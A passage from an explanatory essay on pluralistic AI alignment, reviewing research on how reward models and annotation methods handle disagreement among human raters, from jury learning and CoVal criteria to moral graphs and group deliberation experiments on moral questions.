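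1. **Learn shared components.** From a large set of comparisons by many annotators, the developer fits a small number of reward functions that together capture how people's preferences vary. Each annotator gets a list of weights, one per component, and the weighted sum is that annotator's personal reward model.
2. **Hold a jury vote.** The language model writes several candidate responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them all, and a voting rule picks the winner.
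3. **Update the jury.** Later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the components fixed, fits only the new people's weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

A response might strongly express care (+2) and mildly oppose authority (−1). An annotator with weights of 1.2 on care and −0.4 on authority would score it 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. Another annotator, with weights of 0.5 on care and 1.2 on authority, would score it 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Freedman cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

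Freedman tested the procedure on simulated historical annotators, with no judgements by real people. The test used six moral dimensions from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman wrote the typical weights for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by hand. The sixteenth-century annotators, for instance, were three-quarters "traditionalists" and one-quarter "reformists". Freedman also fixed the components in advance, so the test did not cover learning them from data, which is the hardest part of the first step. Given these assumptions, the fitted reward models ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the annotators' true weights did.

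Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules produced the same most frequent winner on only one of the three questions.

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury elected the sixteenth-century jury's favourite more often than any other response under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. It usually elected the twentieth-century jury's favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules. This is probably because the sixteenth-century jurors ranked the responses much more alike than the others did, so their first choices went to the same response. Whether a united third of a jury wins can therefore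 depend on the voting rule. Freedman preferred instant-runoff voting because near-copies of a response do not change the election result.

Freedman also proposes dropping jurors after a set number of periods and derives a limit on how far the jury can drift from the current population. The distance is at most the sum of three terms: the error in estimating jurors' weights, the error from having a limited number of jurors, and (ω − 1)δ / 2, where ω is the number of periods a juror stays in the pool and δ is the most the population's values can move in one period. With five periods, the last term is 2δ. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger, which reduces the second term, but it also increases the third.

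This guarantee covers only values that the original components can express. If people come to care about something that did not vary in the first dataset, no set of weights on the old components will capture it. The developer would have to learn new components, which the method is meant to avoid. The vote also does not measure how strongly jurors feel, since each juror contributes only a ranking.

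### What changed when models learned from real ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from real people to compare ways of handling disagreement. The 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They used five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and gave 27,375 ratings in total. About three people rated each response, and they differed in 85.3% of cases.

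The researchers then trained seven models, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better- and worse-rated responses without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
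|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion is better supported, because averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also replaces the dissenters' ratings with a single number.

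Random tie-breaking may be a simpler explanation for why majority voting did little better than using one rater. Three raters on a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, such as 2, 3 and 5, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Training on the unanimous items gave the worst results, but there were also far fewer of them. Most importantly, the experiment measured toxicity, not whether any minority's views had more influence on the trained models.

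Finer rating scales also helped. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to get the coarser ones, and people who see only two options might answer differently. The two-point version also contained less data because it left out neutral answers.

The study found trade-offs between aims and between groups. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159, less than the 0.243 from training on toxicity alone. It raised emotional awareness by 0.084, not significantly more than the 0.068 from training on toxicity alone. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on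 Black participants'.

GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard, so these results are not necessarily improvements. Black participants had tended to rate the original responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. If the two groups disagree about what emotional awareness is, a single outside judge can't show which group's model is better.

### Can language models supply the missing annotators?

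Repeated human judgements are expensive, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried synthetic ones in *Beyond the Binary*. They had the language model Llama 3 70B judge each pair of responses ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The split sets a margin between 0 and 1, with 10–0 giving 1, 7–3 giving 0.4 and 5–5 giving 0. Training then pushes the score of the response the human annotator chose further above the other response's score when the margin is larger.

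The test set had 150 pairs of responses, and three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. For prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It hardly changed for prompts with one correct answer. The gains are small, the test set is small, and the target was three people's guesses about what others would choose.

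Another problem with the formula is that the margin depends on how united the synthetic judges are, whichever response they favour. If all ten disagree with the human annotator, the margin is still 1, and training enforces the lone human judgement as firmly as if everyone had agreed with it. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic judgements may misrepresent groups of users, and that their method doesn't solve the problem of a tyrannical majority.

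*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, EACL 2026) tests more directly whether language models can predict how real annotators split. It uses five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot responses. The models, which had between 8 and 671 billion parameters, saw the same guidelines as the annotators and had to state what percentage of annotators would choose a given label.

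The study compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items where annotators disagreed heavily, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models did in only 18% of matched comparisons. On a random sample of items, the results were mixed. Asking an ordinary chat model to reason step by step before answering usually helped, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model diverged. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's output took account of their different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages this uniform treatment of annotators.

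None of the language models did well on the heavily disputed items. On these items, between one third and two thirds of annotators chose a given label, so a constant guess of 50% would never have missed by more than 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, every prompting method missed by at least 19 points on every dataset. The comparison is harsh because a constant guess would do badly on ordinary items, but it shows how often the models predicted agreement where there was none.

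Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the language models on most of the datasets. Chatbot preferences, the kind of data that RLHF uses, were hard for both. On the random sample, the small models' predictions of which pairs would divide annotators had almost no correlation with the real pattern, and the best language model's correlation was only 0.23. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which dates from early 2025, so newer systems may do better. On this evidence, a language model could help to flag items that need more human judgements, but it can't yet replace the annotators.

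### Who chooses the groups, the weights and the seats?

Every method that gives a minority more influence needs someone to choose which minority. In jury learning, the designer chooses. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study gave different reasons for their choices. Thirteen of the 16 wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. These aims can conflict, and the ratings can't show which is right.

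On assisted dying, a designer might reserve jury seats for doctors, disabled people, religious believers or people with a terminal illness. Each choice depends on a view about whose stake matters most. Even if the annotators' rankings stay the same, A beats B by seven votes to five when seven of the twelve jurors come from the larger camp, and B wins by the same margin when seven come from the smaller camp.

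Gordon and colleagues accept that a designer could use the tool to exclude a group, on purpose or by accident. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it, which would make the choice visible, though not neutral. If a developer doesn't choose a jury, the people who happened to label the data act as one, and in the toxicity dataset 74% of them were White.

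## Does a rating show what an annotator values?

Soft labels, juries and max-min training all take for granted that a judgement shows what the annotator wants. Consider one of the 45 people who ranked response A, the one that takes a side on assisted dying, last. That ranking could be evidence of several things:

| | What it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The answer the annotator entered | The dataset |
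| Stable preference | A leaning the annotator would show again | The same answer a few days later, or to a reworded question |
| Considered judgement | A view the annotator holds after weighing the relevant facts and arguments | An answer that survives new information, objections and time to think |
| Value | What the annotator cares about that makes one response better than another | The annotator's reasons, and choices in other cases that fit them |

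RLHF records annotators' clicks, which may not reflect stable preferences. An annotator can also consistently prefer B to A without ever having thought about it. Even two annotators with the same considered judgement may hold different values, since they can rank A last for different reasons.

### When the same person gives different ratings

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many survey respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human feedback.

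In the PRISM dataset, some annotators happened to score an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator greeted a chatbot with "Hello" three times and scored the same polite reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader is thinking about.

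These proportions apply only to cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. Among all 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20%. Some of that variation may also be better explained by what each item was compared with than by a missing preference. PRISM participants scored opening replies side by side, so the same greeting could score lower next to a livelier one than next to a worse one.

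In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of its prompts are equivalent in meaning, in the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. That could be a reaction to the wording, as the researchers believe, or a slip, and there is no way to tell which from a single rating.

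Ghafouri and colleagues found that these inconsistencies did not cancel out over many annotators. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. A filter could therefore remove people with more moderate views. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

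Choosing between two responses is easier than giving a score, but people don't always repeat their choices either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses to their own past questions, written with and without stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, rising to 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and falling to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining comparisons, they may have changed only to "about the same", which was also an option.

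The sample is small and the questions were mostly everyday ones, so people might be more consistent about assisted dying. But the result suggests a limit on any reward model, which can hardly predict someone's choices more reliably than that person repeats them. It also suggests that it is worth asking people how strongly they prefer a response.

An unstable preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object to treating it like a settled conviction or a random click.

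### Several acceptable answers, one recorded winner

An annotator may also have a clear view that the task gives them no way to express. The hundred rankings of responses about assisted dying do not show which responses each person would accept. The rankings would be the same whether everyone accepts their top two responses or only their favourite. In the first case, all 100 people accept B, 55 accept A and 45 accept C. In the second, 55 accept A, 45 accept B and nobody accepts C.

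In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about acceptability directly. They generated 107 prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and then generated three responses to each prompt. For each prompt, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysians judged whether each response was acceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none.

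The researchers use the question of when Malaysia became independent to show why several answers might be acceptable. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A dataset that keeps only the more popular answer would train a model to treat the other as worse.

Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three judges. For 44 prompts, there was no single most accepted response, so picking one winner would have been arbitrary. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can make annotators appear to agree, as RLHF assumes they do, because it always produces a winner.

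Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% figure therefore shows that participants accepted responses readily, but not that the accepted responses reflected different cultural outlooks. The written explanations are better evidence of that. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business norms, because it explained what was at stake.

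An annotator may also accept two responses but prefer one of them. If a chatbot can give only one response, its developer may reasonably want to know which one annotators prefer. Losing information about what else they accept is more serious for a developer who aims at Overton pluralism and so needs to know every answer that people accept.

### What OpenAI learned by asking for reasons

Researchers can ask annotators why they ranked responses as they did. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and showed each of them between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good response.

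OpenAI wanted to compare these views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec, which the participants never read. They called this the Model Spec Ranker, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

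The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreement was also concentrated in a few topics, so an average can make the overall agreement look more reassuring than it is.

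The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

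OpenAI adopted some of the proposals after an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI set aside two of them, more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. The study suggests why. A participant who judges one political message has no reason to think about what happens when a chatbot writes millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. Participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

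These considerations might have changed some participants' minds, but the study had no stage for presenting them to participants. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists both as limitations and says that improvement will require methods that give people more context and "more time for deliberation". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment.

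### From rankings to written criteria

The criteria that participants rated in this study became a separate dataset. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe how they built it:

1. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria, such as "present arguments for and against". They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).
2. Participants could also write their own criteria and rate them. Nobody else saw or rated these.
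3. The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including ones that conflict. CoVal-core keeps up to four per prompt. Language models and human reviewers produced it by merging criteria with the same meaning, then selecting the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

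In CoVal-core, a new response's score is the share of the criteria that it meets. In CoVal-full, each criterion that the response meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the total is then divided by the highest achievable total. One person's strong view can therefore count for nearly as much as the milder view of 16 people. For example, a criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people adds 6 × 2 = 12 to the total, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10.

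However, this formula also averages away disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the criterion adds nothing to the score, just like one that nobody cares about, even though the full dataset records the conflict.

#### How well the criteria predict rankings

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, rank responses to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt they ranked three responses: the original favourite, a rewrite that incorporated some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

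When one response had a higher score than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed more often with the group's average ranking, matching its order for 75% of pairs with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core.

How often people agree with each other helps explain the gap between these results. Hitzig and colleagues measured agreement as the share of pairs of raters who chose the same winner. Suppose 70% of people prefer the same response in every pair of responses. Two randomly chosen people would then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and even a score that always identified the majority's favourite would match only 70% of individual choices. A score that identified it in three-quarters of the pairs of responses would match 60%, close to the actual result. Much of the apparent error could therefore be disagreement between people that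 no single score can capture.

The 75% may still overstate how well the scores match the group's ordering. On the four responses in the original study, they matched it for only 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare. The new result may be better partly because the test included responses rewritten to meet the criteria, so it partly measured whether people liked those rewrites.

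#### What the shorter version loses

One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the practice of a man having several wives, in rural Senegal. The criteria in the two versions included:

| Issue | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Explain the relevant Islamic context; also, avoid religious commentary unless asked | Nothing |
| Women | Point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women; also, assess benefits and harms | Mention the effect on gender equality |
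| Tone | Neither praise nor condemn the practice | Neither praise nor condemn the practice |
| Style | Use simple analogies | Use simple analogies |

CoVal-core omits the disagreement about religion, so a developer who read only CoVal-core would not know that one participant wanted Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary. It also reduces the criterion about patriarchal power to a neutral instruction that a single sentence could satisfy. It keeps the advice to use analogies because that advice conflicts with no other criterion.

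Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also report that it ranks about 90% of response pairs in the same order as the longer version, and conclude that it keeps most of the signal. That is true of the signal that predicts average rankings. But because those rankings are averages, a good match with them can't show whether minority views have survived.

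### Questioning one person at a time

Written criteria still depend on what people can put into words without help, so some researchers have used language models to interview people about their judgements.

#### Reflective dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, illustrate their method with a simple game. Four computer-controlled characters each own an orchard on a grid that contains apples and garbage. The user watches short clips of one character and says whether it behaves respectfully, and why. The dialogue then has three stages:

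1. A language model guesses the user's reason. It might suggest that the user cares about whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also offers alternatives, such as whether the character picks up garbage or steals apples.
2. The user corrects the guess and says whether the alternatives matter. If their definition of respect has changed, they can explain the original clips again.
3. The model judges further clips and asks the user about the one it is least sure of. If it gives a 55% chance of "respectful" and 45% of "disrespectful", for example, its uncertainty is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9.

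A language model then uses the whole conversation as instructions for judging new behaviour on the user's behalf. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies of this method. In the first, 21 students used it to define respect in the orchard game. The resulting models judged new clips correctly 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that collected explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. These figures give respectful and disrespectful clips equal weight. In the second study, nine students said what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

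The advantage of a personal model depended on how much people disagreed. A small neural network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance on the respect task, where participants defined respect in very different ways. On the self-driving car task, where they agreed more, a pooled network reached 77% accuracy, but it used 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue used only six examples.

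Many participants said that their idea of respect changed during the exercise, and several credited the model's suggestions. Reflection is meant to have this effect, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test clips after the dialogue, so if the model persuaded someone that garbage matters, their labels would fit the conversation better whether they had discovered something they already cared about or adopted a suggestion. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the test weeks later or have the model suggest different alternatives to different people.

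#### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to identify the values behind people's opinions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects something you cherish, while needing one that is open is merely instrumental.

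They tested their method on 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The process then had three steps:

1. **Interview.** GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
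2. **Comparison.** GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
3. **Ranking.** If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network is the moral graph. They ranked its values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

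The graph contained 85 values. One value behind conservative answers about abortion was helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. One behind liberal answers was helping her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A chatbot could do both, so these values are easier to reconcile than the slogans. In the assisted-dying example, such an interview could distinguish people who oppose the practice from those who only object to a chatbot that takes sides.

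When participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89% said its position was fair. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on this work, describes the graph as a way to identify a group's wisest values.

That description is too strong for the evidence so far. GPT-4 wrote each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom. A "yes" might therefore mean that the new value is wiser, or only that the story was convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias and call for more work on how far stories can sway people. One test would be to show half of the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction. If many of them also called that change wiser, the arrows would be weak evidence of which values are wiser.

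### Why collecting reasons is not yet deliberation

These methods give a developer much more information than a click does, but they do not let participants answer one another. In CoVal, the participant who wanted Islamic context never learned that someone else wanted no religious commentary, so neither could explain why it mattered or propose a compromise. The researchers settled the conflict by leaving both criteria out of the shorter version.

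In reflective dialogue, the participant hears suggestions and may change their mind. But all the suggestions come from a language model, which has no stake in the outcome and does not represent anyone who disagrees. People in a group discussion might raise considerations that the model would not, although they can also put social pressure on each other.

The moral graph comes closest to an exchange because participants read about other people's values. About 70% said they had learned something about those values. But the person whose value appeared in a story could not correct GPT-4's account of it, and a reader with an objection could only answer "no" or "not sure".

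## What changes when people discuss a question before they judge it?

Supporters of deliberation expect exchanging reasons to improve people's judgements. Participants learn facts, such as which safeguards an assisted-dying law contains. They hear reasons they had not thought of, for instance that a chatbot that takes sides speaks to millions of voters at once. They may also meet someone the decision affects, such as a patient who wants the option of an assisted death or a disabled person who fears being pressured into one.

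But people also change their answers because they want to please the others, get tired of arguing or defer to a confident speaker. A change after discussion is therefore not necessarily an improvement, and a good experiment has to establish why people changed their answers and whether they keep the new ones.

### Discussion in annotation work

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to reserve discussion for the items that need it, because discussion takes much more time than a click. Annotators mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point, and a wide range means that the annotator finds the item ambiguous. If one annotator puts a comment's toxicity between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, they disagree even though both are fairly sure.

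The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score compares the overlap between two ranges with the overlap expected by chance. In this example the ranges don't overlap, while a randomly placed range of the same width would cover about 0.2 of the other, so the pair's disagreement is 0.2.

Ambiguous items get more context, such as the earlier comment that a comment replied to. Disputed items go to two or three people, who discuss them in a live chat. The group writes a guideline for future annotators rather than settling the item's label. An example is "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic."

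Chen and Zhang tested the system by having annotators rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for toxicity. New annotators then rated the same items with the added context or the new guidelines.

| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity with added context (most ambiguous tenth of items) | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement with new guidelines (most disputed tenth of items) | 22.2% | 11.2% |

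The disputed tenth is only five of the 50 items, and items chosen for their extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. However, added context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same five items, which suggests that the guidelines had some effect of their own. Across all the items, the guidelines made no significant difference, and average disagreement rose slightly. These results support using discussion selectively.

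The researchers paid 40 people $20 each for an hour of discussion. The discussions produced 11 guidelines, at about $73 each before bonuses. An annotator who rated ten comments earned $7. A guideline can be reused on any number of items, so the cost may be worth it for a large dataset.

But like other instructions, a guideline can hide annotators' own views. Under the guideline about policies, an annotator who thinks it is toxic to propose deporting an ethnic group would have to rate such a proposal as acceptable.

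Another way to save money is to have a language model ask the questions that other annotators would ask. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), 133 people each labelled two items. They judged whether a product review was sarcastic and whether a sentence expressed a particular relation, for example whether a report that Litvinenko died "in his home in London" expresses that he lived there. Claude 3 Haiku then questioned them Socratically, asking for evidence and raising other readings. Participants had to reply at least twice about each item before they could relabel it.

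Khadar and colleagues compared the results with a 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which annotators discussed the same items with each other:

| | Questioned by the model | Discussion between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Relation labels changed | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Sarcasm labels changed | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy on relation items with a known answer | 53.5%, then 64.8% | 47.2%, then 48.9% |
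| Labels given as "very sure" | 57.5%, then 85.3% | 65.7%, then 66.4% |

Participants took about 20 minutes and earned $5, whereas people in the 2018 experiment spent up to four hours on ten items. Sessions with the model are easier to organise because nobody has to wait for a partner.

It is less clear whether discussion improves judgement. The researchers did not assign people at random to the two kinds of discussion, and the known answers covered only 71 of the new labels. All of the gain in accuracy came from sentences whose correct label was "not expressed". On sentences that did express the relation, accuracy fell slightly. The model sometimes gave participants the false rule that a sentence had to state the relation outright. A model biased towards "not expressed" would raise accuracy on this set, where most mistakes were labelling a relation as expressed when it was not, but could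 lower accuracy on another set.

The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the model's most common type of message was approval of the participant's label. One participant compared the chat to "an echo chamber", while another felt that the model would never accept their inference. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not offer the less common perspectives that a human partner could. Their two tasks had little to do with values, and talking to the model changed few labels on sarcasm, the more subjective task.

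### When groups agree on a moral question

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) studied moral disagreement among audiences at live events, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants heard four scenarios, including one about ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. For each, they rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10 and how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a shared rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. Afterwards, everyone gave an individual rating again.

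Opinions were far apart, with between 34% and 56% of people choosing 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Groups agreed less often when their members' ratings were further apart. Among groups with the same spread, those with one member midway between the other two agreed more often. A group at 0, 5 and 10 was therefore more likely to agree than one at 0, 9 and 10, although the second group already had a majority near 10.

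Groups were also more likely to agree when the people at the extremes were unsure and the person in the middle was sure. Navajas and colleagues call people who are confident in a middle rating "confident grays". They are not especially rare, since 29% of those who rated the abortion scenario 5 put their confidence at 8 or more. The middle person's first rating also had the most influence on the group's rating.

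The researchers conclude that these groups reached agreement through mediation, in which someone who sees merit in both sides brings the others together. This would explain why the middle person had the most influence, but so would a group simply adopting its middle rating. Adopting the middle rating would not explain why the middle person's confidence mattered. However, the researchers did not assign confidence at random, and people who are sure of a moderate view may also be better at persuading others.

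In groups that agreed, some of the movement lasted at least until the final rating. A one-point difference in one extreme member's first rating was associated with a difference of about 0.33 points in the other extreme member's final rating. This association was close to zero in groups that did not agree and among people from a separate sample of 98 who rated the scenarios twice without talking.

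A developer could use this result to choose a panel on assisted dying, by including people who are sure that the answer depends on the circumstances. The panel would probably agree more often, but it would also lean towards those people's views, so the choice of these mediators would partly decide the outcome.

People seem to underestimate how often moral and political discussions end in consensus. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, Niella and Hodges (2020) found that pairs who talked face to face reached consensus more often than was predicted by participants who only imagined the conversation. Asking annotators to predict how a discussion would end is therefore a poor substitute for holding it.

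### Do people keep the group's verdict when they are alone?

*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports two experiments with 143 people in total. The experiments also appeared in a journal article, *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022). Participants judged characters who break a moral rule to benefit many people. In one scenario, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants rated the decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). They did this first alone, then in a group, usually of four or five people, that had three minutes to agree, and then alone again.

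In the first experiment, held face to face, groups accepted the rule-breaking more readily than their members did in private before or after the discussion. The members' two private verdicts hardly differed. In the second, held by video call, the average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in groups, then fell to 4.01 in private afterwards. The rise was statistically significant but the fall was not, so only the first experiment clearly shows people returning to their earlier views.

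Keshmirian suggests that being in a group reduces the stress of approving a violation. Anxiety did fall during the group stage of the second experiment, but it fell further once participants were alone again, and their verdicts then were no more accepting than the groups' had been. Lower anxiety therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate concern for consequences from concern for moral rules. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did but were no less sensitive to rules, which also fits poorly with the idea that groups mind breaking rules less.

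A similar return appeared when real money was at stake. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave each of 216 participants ten points, worth €0.50 apiece, to keep or donate to a local refugee organisation. Participants decided alone, then in groups of three after up to 15 minutes of anonymous chat, then alone again. The researchers called participants who kept more than six points selfish and those who kept fewer than six generous. Some groups had only one type and others were mixed.

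| Average points kept | Alone | In the group | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Selfish groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Mixed groups | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

The small changes in the generous groups could be due to chance, but the selfish and mixed groups kept significantly less than their members had kept alone. Most of that effect disappeared in the last round. About half of the groups decided by median vote, so their members did not need to agree, yet 29 of these 37 voted unanimously. This suggests that members felt some pressure to agree on a figure.

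*Deliberation and Polarization* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, describes deliberation as a temporary depolarising mechanism. That is a fair description of these groups, but participants had only one short chat, and each had a financial reason to go back to their first choice. People who judge a chatbot's answers have no such reason, so the views they form in discussion might last longer.

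### Which verdict should train a system?

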